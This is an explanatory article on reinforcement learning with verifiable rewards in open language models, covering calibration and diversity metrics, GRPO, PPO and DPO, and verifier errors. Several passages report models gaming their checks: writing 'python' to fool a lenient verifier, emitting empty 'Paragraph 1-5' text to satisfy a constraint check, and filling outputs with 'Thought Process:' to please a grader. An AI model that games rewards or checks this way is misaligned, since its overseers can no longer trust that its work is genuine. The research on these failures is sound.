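# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in open language models, and its effect on confidence and output diversity

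## What do post-training, confidence, calibration and output diversity mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on answers that a program can mark right or wrong. The program, called a verifier, might compare the model's final number with a known solution or run tests on code the model has written. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results, usually as the last of several stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Researchers worry that a model trained this way might become more certain of its answers than its accuracy justifies, and that its answers to any one prompt might grow more alike. Open models such as Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, let outsiders check for both effects, because the developers also publish copies of the model saved during training.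 The findings depend a good deal on how confidence and diversity are measured.

### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

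A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so its probabilities reflect how such text tends to continue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tulu 3 405B names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

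To produce text, software picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours probable tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Temperature therefore changes how varied the outputs are without changing the model, so a fair comparison of two models has to use the same temperature for both or tune it for each model.

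### Post-training and open recipes

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they show it prompts with example responses, and it learns to predict those responses token by token. Preference optimisation works on whole responses. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, so the model also learns what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate model to score them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, another open model family, built their preference pairs. They collected candidate responses from 20 outside models and from their own SFT checkpoints, and had GPT-4o score each for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They used the response with the highest average score as the preferred one and drew the rejected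 one from the rest. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 939,344 prompts.

Many developers publish only the weights, the numbers that define the finished model. Weights are enough to run the model and read its token probabilities. A fully open recipe adds the training data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each post-training stage. With those checkpoints, a researcher can put the same questions to the model before and after RLVR. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, used base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints for Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning it used only the base and final models, and a researcher comparing only those two cannot separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of the earlier stages. Even between consecutive checkpoints, both the training data and the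 algorithm change.

### Three kinds of confidence

Sequence confidence is computed from the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply them, which gives the probability of that exact string. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so 200 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.13. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.99 in the same case. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried to pick the best of several programs by the model's own probabilities. Ranking by the average log-probability, which gives the same order as the geometric mean, beat a random pick. Ranking by the summed log-probability, which gives the same order as the product, could do slightly worse than random.

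Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes out, such as "80%". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, obtained it by asking for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The model generates this figure as it does any other text. After writing "Confidence:", it has a probability for each number that could come next, as it would for any other token (*ConfTuner*, 2025).

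Sample agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question, used another model to judge whether differently worded answers were equivalent, and took the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. The reasoning is that a confident model should answer consistently, though *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

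The three measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked how many prime numbers there are between 100 and 150. It lists them, misses 127, and answers "9", when the right answer is 10. Because it has just listed nine numbers, it gives the token "9" a probability of 0.98, so the sequence confidence of the final answer is 0.98. Asked how sure it is, it writes "80%". Over ten fresh attempts it answers 10 four times, 9 three times, 11 twice and 8 once, so sample agreement for "9" is 0.3. The high token probability measures how well the answer fits the list, and is little evidence that the list is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for why answer-token probabilities are poorly calibrated in its reasoning models: the model has usually committed to an answer before it reaches the answer line.

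Measures of confidence also disagree in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, sample agreement and classifiers trained on internal activations in five Qwen2.5 models. Raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the internal classifiers. The models were also asked to state their confidence in three formats (a number, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing), and no two formats correlated above 0.25.

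Sequence confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five models and four question sets. The geometric mean averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or sequence confidence looked better calibrated. A claim that a training stage made a model "more confident" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured and with what prompt.

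### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

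ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.55. In the upper bin, 45 answers are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. In the lower bin, 22 answers are right, so accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

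ECE does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that guesses at random on two-choice questions and always reports 50% confidence gets a perfect score. ECE also depends on the number of bins. On one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues' internal classifiers had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the 100 answers above, the score is 0.2355. This equals a reliability term for miscalibration (0.024), minus a resolution term for how well the confidence levels sort answers by accuracy (0.0096), plus an uncertainty term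 that depends only on overall accuracy (0.2211). The uncertainty term is by far the largest here, so two models with different accuracy can have quite different Brier scores for reasons unrelated to their confidence. When the score changes, the total alone also doesn't show which term changed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example scores 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the level of confidence, so a model that put 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one would score 1 while being badly overconfident.

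Ghosh and colleagues show why one measure is not enough. On the same 842 questions, stated confidence had the better ECE, about half that of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but sample agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, which also made it less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

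When comparing a model before and after training, ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. If training lifts the upper bin in the example from 45 right answers to 51 and leaves confidence unchanged, the gap there shrinks to 0.10 and ECE halves to 0.06. Even if confidence in that bin rose to 0.99, the gap would be 0.14 and ECE would still fall, to 0.084. Ma and colleagues raise this problem for reinforcement learning and also report positive calibration error (PCE), which adds up the gaps only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. If 30 of the 40 answers at 0.55 had been right instead of 22, ECE in the original example would be 0.20, but PCE would stay at 0.12 because it excludes the underconfident bin.

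PCE excludes underconfidence but still depends on accuracy. In the example with 51 right answers, both PCE and ECE halve. Studies therefore need to report average confidence and accuracy alongside PCE. Huang and colleagues use a more concrete measure, the number of wrong answers with a sequence confidence of 0.95 or more. The original example has 15 of these high-confidence errors, which are 15% of all answers but 45% of the wrong ones, so it matters which total a study divides by.

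### Entropy and the variety of outputs

Entropy, −Σ p ln p summed over the possible outcomes, measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.90. Answer entropy is the entropy of the final answers over repeated samples. In the prime-number case, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, here about 3.6 answers. When answers are phrases, researchers first group those that mean the same thing, and often call the resulting measure semantic entropy.

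A model that words one solution in many ways has high token entropy but low answer entropy. A model can also have low average token entropy and still reach several different answers, if its output varies at one early point and is almost deterministic after that.

Essays, summaries and stories have no final answer to tally, so researchers compare whole texts. They usually measure semantic diversity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) draw 16 outputs per prompt and average the cosine distance between every pair. An average of zero means the outputs are semantically identical.

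They also compute the Vendi score, which *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapted from the way ecologists count species. The score is calculated from a matrix containing the similarity of every pair of the n outputs, divided by n. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. It gives an effective number of dissimilar outputs, from 1 to n. The two measures respond differently as variety grows. The table below assumes 16 outputs in equal groups, identical within a group and completely dissimilar between groups.

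| Distinct groups among 16 outputs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

Going from eight groups to four lowers the mean distance by only 0.13 but halves the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng make the same criticism of average similarity in general. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 embedding-based measures respond to the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly items are spread across them, and how far apart the categories are. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Each of their datasets had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for 16 answers to one prompt.

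Lexical diversity is variety in wording. A simple measure is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so Karouzos and colleagues use a variant that corrects for length. Ten paraphrases of one idea can score high on lexical diversity and low on semantic diversity, so "less diverse" is ambiguous unless the type of diversity is specified. Karouzos and colleagues also measure logical diversity, using a classifier to judge whether pairs of outputs imply or contradict each other.

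### Solving a problem in k attempts

For tasks with a verifier there is a more practical test of variety. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

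Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the final score averages this over all problems. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, it gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Chen and colleagues prove that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is biased. It gives 0.67 in this example. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the C(n, k) formula assumes the samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt and n is reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for k up to 100.

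The code model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Variety among the samples accounts for part of such gains. For a smaller version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 attempts has to succeed. Two models with the same pass@1 can also differ sharply at larger k. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest has a pass@10 of 50%, while one with an even chance on each attempt at every problem has a pass@10 of 99.9%. High pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as the verifier does in training or testing.

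### Why calibration and diversity are separate properties

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy across many questions, and diversity is how much its outputs vary for a single prompt. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model could always give the same answer to a given question, state 60% confidence on every question and be right on 60% of them. It would be perfectly calibrated but have no diversity. A model that gives ten different answers to one question, each with 95% confidence, is diverse but badly calibrated.

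The separation is weaker for sample agreement, because agreement also measures how spread out the answers are. When all samples give one answer, agreement is 1 and answer entropy is 0 by definition, and the model is calibrated only if such answers are always right. Anything that narrows the range of final answers therefore raises sample agreement, whatever happens to accuracy, while stated confidence may not change. Samples can still vary in method or wording without lowering agreement. For example, sixteen different correct proofs of one theorem all reach the same result. Calibration does not apply to a request for a short story, which has no correct answer, but diversity still matters to a user who asks for ten stories.

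## How does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards work?

SFT and DPO train a model on responses that developers gathered beforehand. In RLVR the model writes its own responses during training, and a verifier scores them. One training step runs like this:

1. The software draws a batch of prompts, each paired with a known answer or a checking program.
2. The model samples one or more answers to every prompt.
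3. The verifier checks each answer and returns a reward, usually a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer did than expected.
5. It changes the weights slightly, so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less.

The next step starts from the updated model. According to Lambert, RLVR can go through the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes one or two passes.

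If the model makes eight attempts at the earlier question of how many primes lie between 100 and 150, and two give the correct answer, 10, the verifier rewards those two and gives the other six nothing. The developers supply no worked solution, so the model can learn only from successes it happens to produce. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that missed 127 but wrongly counted 133 (which is 7 × 19) would also reach 10 and earn the full reward.

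### The objective

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, train the policy to maximise the following quantity, averaged over prompts x and sampled answers y:

E[v(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here v(x, y) is the verifier's reward, which equals α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They set α to 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further, so the first term is ten times the chance of a correct answer.

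The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π_θ ÷ π_ref) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

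A rough calculation suggests that the penalty is small compared with the reward. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 25% of the time, and training shifts all the probability onto its correct answers while keeping their relative proportions. Each of those answers becomes four times as probable, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.05, the value for the 8B model, the penalty is 0.07, while the expected reward rises from 2.5 to 10. Even if training made a one-in-a-million answer certain, the penalty would be only 0.69. The penalty adds up over tokens, so it mostly discourages changes that affect the whole of a long response, such as a new style or language.

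Developers of many later reasoning models, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, removed the penalty. According to Lambert, they did so because training runs had grown longer and verifier rewards seemed harder to exploit than the learned rewards for which developers had introduced the penalty.

### Verifiers for maths, instructions and code

For grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, Tulu 3's verifier compares the last number in the response with the answer key. Competition problems from the MATH dataset are harder to check because the answer may be a fraction or an algebraic expression. The verifier tries to extract the answer from a set format, from the last "boxed" command (which typesets a frame around a result), and from the text between the last two dollar signs, which enclose formulas. Lambert and colleagues adopted this flexible method because models often didn't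 use the format specified in the prompt. In evaluation, it sometimes raised scores by as much as 10 points over using the set format alone.

Instruction constraints are requirements such as including certain keywords, using a letter a given number of times or writing five paragraphs. Tulu 3 has one checking function for each constraint template. A function that counts paragraphs, for example, doesn't check whether they answer the question.

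For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Lambert's example is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, tested at n = 0, 1 and 10. Usually the program earns the reward only if it passes every test, though some developers give partial credit. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, used test cases from programming competitions, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other verifiable tasks: formal proofs that software such as Lean can check line by line, factual questions whose answers can be looked up in a database, and games with a winner.

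Developers often add small rewards for the form of a response. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for placing its reasoning between specified tags, and later rewarded R1 for staying in one language. Tulu 3's training subtracts 10 points when a response reaches the length limit without finishing.

### From rewards to updates

A reward for a problem that the model nearly always solves should change the weights less than a reward for a rare success. Training algorithms therefore convert the reward into an advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

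PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the value network, to predict the response's final reward at every token. In the prime-number example, a good value network's prediction would drop where the model skips 127, so the tokens there would get a negative advantage and the correct steps before them would not. Lambert and colleagues used PPO for Tulu 3 and got the best results when they started the value network from a model trained to score responses, which suggests that the value network's quality matters a lot.

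PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token it computes the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the answer. It then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Tulu 3 uses ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and its advantage is positive, the batch stops pushing it up once it passes 0.36. If the advantage is negative, the push ends below 0.24. The next batch sets new limits around the new probabilities, so clipping slows the movement without capping the total.

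GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the value network, which saves the memory that another large network would take up. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's own average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With two correct answers out of eight and rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. A reward of 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would also grow tenfold. *OR Else* (2026) points out that results depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations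 by seven instead of eight, as statisticians do for samples, would give advantages of 1.62 and −0.54.

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. In a wrong attempt at the prime-number question, it therefore lowers the probability of the tokens that correctly list 101 and 103, as well as those that contain the mistake. Over many samples this effect partly cancels out, because correct attempts contain the same correct tokens and raise their probability.

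The table gives the advantages for other groups of eight. The last two columns leave out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does.

| Correct out of 8 | Correct answer, GRPO | Wrong answer, GRPO | Correct answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
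| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The division gives extra weight to problems whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Lambert describes this as a bias that has some merit. A lone correct answer to a hard problem may be the most useful answer in the batch, and removing the division reduces its influence relative to groups split evenly between right and wrong answers.

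When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the verifier has no effect on the update. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This probability is 99% at p = 0.5 and 83% at p = 0.2, but 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01. Many developers therefore test the model before training and keep only problems that it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong during training. Both methods save computing time, but neither helps the model with problems it never solves.

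### Correct answers marked wrong

The checker can reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 answers that had a properly boxed result. Two other language models re-marked these, and both judged 87,000 to be correct, which is 38.5% of the rejected answers and less than 9% of all the model's answers. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. Of the 95,000 problems with a rejected answer, 42.1% had at least one that was wrongly rejected.

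Most of the errors came from ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, formatting such as missing spaces, and differences in notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. In the worked example, if the checker wrongly rejected one of the two correct answers, that answer would get an advantage of −0.38 and the other 2.65, so training would make a correct solution less likely. If it rejected both, the group would provide no training signal. Xu and colleagues observed this loss of signal in GRPO runs on hard problems. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, but only about 35% actually had none.

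Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests and language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Results also depend on how a checker is set up. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites.

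How much harm an error does depends on whether the model can learn to cause it. Suppose the verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap that drives learning shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ = 0.05 and ρ⁻ = 0.10, J is 0.85, and training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. At J = 0, training no longer favours them. Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the 500 problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the formula does not predict.

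Predictable verifier errors are more dangerous than random ones. In a simulation by Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared verifiers with deliberate faults and found that, as error increased, true performance fell 2.3 times as steeply with lenient verifiers as with strict ones. Developers may not notice such a failure, because the recorded reward keeps rising. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that the data available during training are generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their remedy requires separate audits of correctness.

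Test scores can rise even when the verifier supplies no useful information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen's earlier training data included the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so results from that family alone warrant some caution.

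### Constraints met at the cost of the request

A program that checks whether a response follows instructions can work as written and still reward a bad response. Lambert and colleagues trained a model on constraint prompts alone with a low KL penalty, β = 0.01, and report that it stopped producing meaningful content. They present β = 0.1 as free of this problem, but some responses at that setting were still odd. One prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs separated by a divider. The model returned the words "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" with dividers in between, and gave no length. A function that counts paragraphs would mark this as correct. A stronger KL penalty discourages such shortcuts, but the verifier still checks only the part of the request that is easy to program.

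Unit tests have the same limitation, since they check a program on only some inputs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker found patches that passed the tests but were known to be wrong for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Formal proof checkers are stricter, but they certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement is a bad translation of the original problem, a valid proof may not solve the problem.

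### Tasks that no program can check, and learned reward models

Lambert contrasts a sum of primes, which has one answer, with a request to explain opportunity cost. Judging the explanation means weighing its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, which can't be done with an answer key. The older method for such tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a neural network, called the reward model, on preference pairs like those used for DPO. The reward model can then score any response to any prompt. The Tulu 3 objective is the RLHF objective with a verifier in place of the reward model.

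A reward model's score is an estimate, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find responses that the model overrates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats avoiding this error as the key advantage of RLVR, and mentions weak test cases as the remaining danger. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, similarly distinguishes checkers that can be trusted from reward models that have to be monitored. The evidence mostly supports this distinction for matching maths answers, since those checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. The distinction is much less clear for code and instruction constraints.

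Unlike a verifier, a reward model can score one wrong answer above another, so a group with no correct answers still produces a signal. Lambert and colleagues tried adding reward-model scores to the verifier's reward on grade-school maths, but the verifier alone gave better test results. They suspect that the extra scores mostly added noise. They tested only one task, on which the starting model already did well, so the result is weak evidence about harder problems where correct answers are rare.

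Many developers now use a language model as the grader, often with a rubric that lists what a good response should contain. This allows training on a wider range of tasks, but it brings back the weaknesses of a learned score. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the grader tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

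### Origins and spread

Lambert remarks that rewarding a learner for correct outcomes is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Several groups had trained language models this way before the method was called RLVR. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR (the self-taught reasoner), which samples worked solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike RLVR, it does not use the wrong attempts. By 2024 Gehring and colleagues were training code models on feedback from running their programs, and Kazemnejad and colleagues were using a variant of PPO with right-or-wrong rewards on the same two maths datasets that Tulu 3 would use.

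Lambert and colleagues introduced the term RLVR with Tulu 3 in November 2024. They had first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but code and instruction constraints can have many acceptable answers, and a program can recognise these without having a single correct answer to compare them with. They extended the earlier maths work by adding instruction constraints and making the method one stage in training a general assistant, so they also had to preserve the model's other abilities.

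OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 two months earlier. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released with open weights in January 2025, as the first models to use this kind of training successfully at scale. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model without any SFT first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to train R1. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the first reinforcement learning stage uses only rule-based rewards, and the last introduces learned preference rewards.

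Other developers followed quickly. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

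By 2026, RLVR had become part of larger systems. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given in November, Lambert (2026) describes recipes that use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train one final model to imitate them all. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, accounts for 55% of the combined computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. The estimate covers all post-training, so the share for RLVR alone is unknown. The tasks have also become longer. In one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes, and the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

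## How do Tulu 3 and later open recipes combine the stages?

Lambert and colleagues built Tulu 3 on Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight base models from Meta with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). They trained each model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and published a checkpoint after every stage. At every size, DPO raised the average score more than RLVR did. RLVR mainly raised maths scores, and the gains differed greatly across the three sizes. Later recipes relied much more on reinforcement learning, and some reordered or omitted stages.

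### The fine-tuning data

Tulu 3's SFT data contain 939,344 prompts. Maths problems make up 36% of them and programming tasks 15%. General conversation and safety prompts account for about 12% each, and the rest cover factual knowledge, other languages and precise instructions. Lambert and colleagues kept existing responses written by people or leading models and mostly had GPT-4o write new ones for the other prompts, so the SFT stage largely trains the model to imitate other language models.

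GPT-4o also wrote many of the problems. Models tend to repeat themselves when asked repeatedly for new maths problems, so each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team searched the training prompts for eight-token sequences that also appeared in a benchmark, which led them to remove 11.3% of one maths dataset. They could not run the same check on Llama 3.1's original training data, which Meta has not published.

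Tulu 3 tested what each part of the SFT mixture contributed by retraining the 8B model without it. Leaving out the maths data lowered GSM8K from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5. Leaving out the persona-based data lowered IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instruction constraints, from 72.8 to 53.6. Leaving out the safety data lowered the safety average from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. SFT data aimed at maths and instruction following had therefore already improved these skills considerably before RLVR trained them further.

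The team also repeated SFT with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The average score ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1 at 8B, but from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B, so chance alone can change a large model's average by more than two points.

### Preference pairs partly from the model itself

Tulu 3 builds its preference pairs with the method that OLMo 2 later reused, with GPT-4o as the judge. The final mix has 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Outside models wrote most of the responses, but in one set of 19,444 pairs, one response in each pair comes from the Tulu 3 SFT model. Such pairs, called on-policy, let the model learn from a judgement of its own response, whereas a pair from two outside models may contrast responses that it would never produce. In a controlled comparison, a mix with on-policy pairs gave a higher average score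 than one with only outside responses.

In other tests, using more unique prompts helped, but expanding the data to 383,000 pairs by pairing additional responses to the same 64,000 prompts did not. The choice of judge hardly mattered, as average scores stayed between 56.6 and 57.3 across five judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o. Preference pairs written for maths and code did not improve scores in those areas, so the team dropped them. Similar pairs for instruction constraints did help. To make these, GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a prompt, and the response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original.

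### The DPO loss

DPO has the same aim as RLHF, which is to maximise a learned reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward r, the policy that achieves this gives a response y the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

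Every policy therefore implies a reward for each response, and one can train the policy directly so that these implied rewards agree with the preference labels. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers the response y_c to y_r with probability σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The Z terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities:

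−ln σ( β ln(π_θ(y_c|x) ÷ π_ref(y_c|x)) − β ln(π_θ(y_r|x) ÷ π_ref(y_r|x)) )

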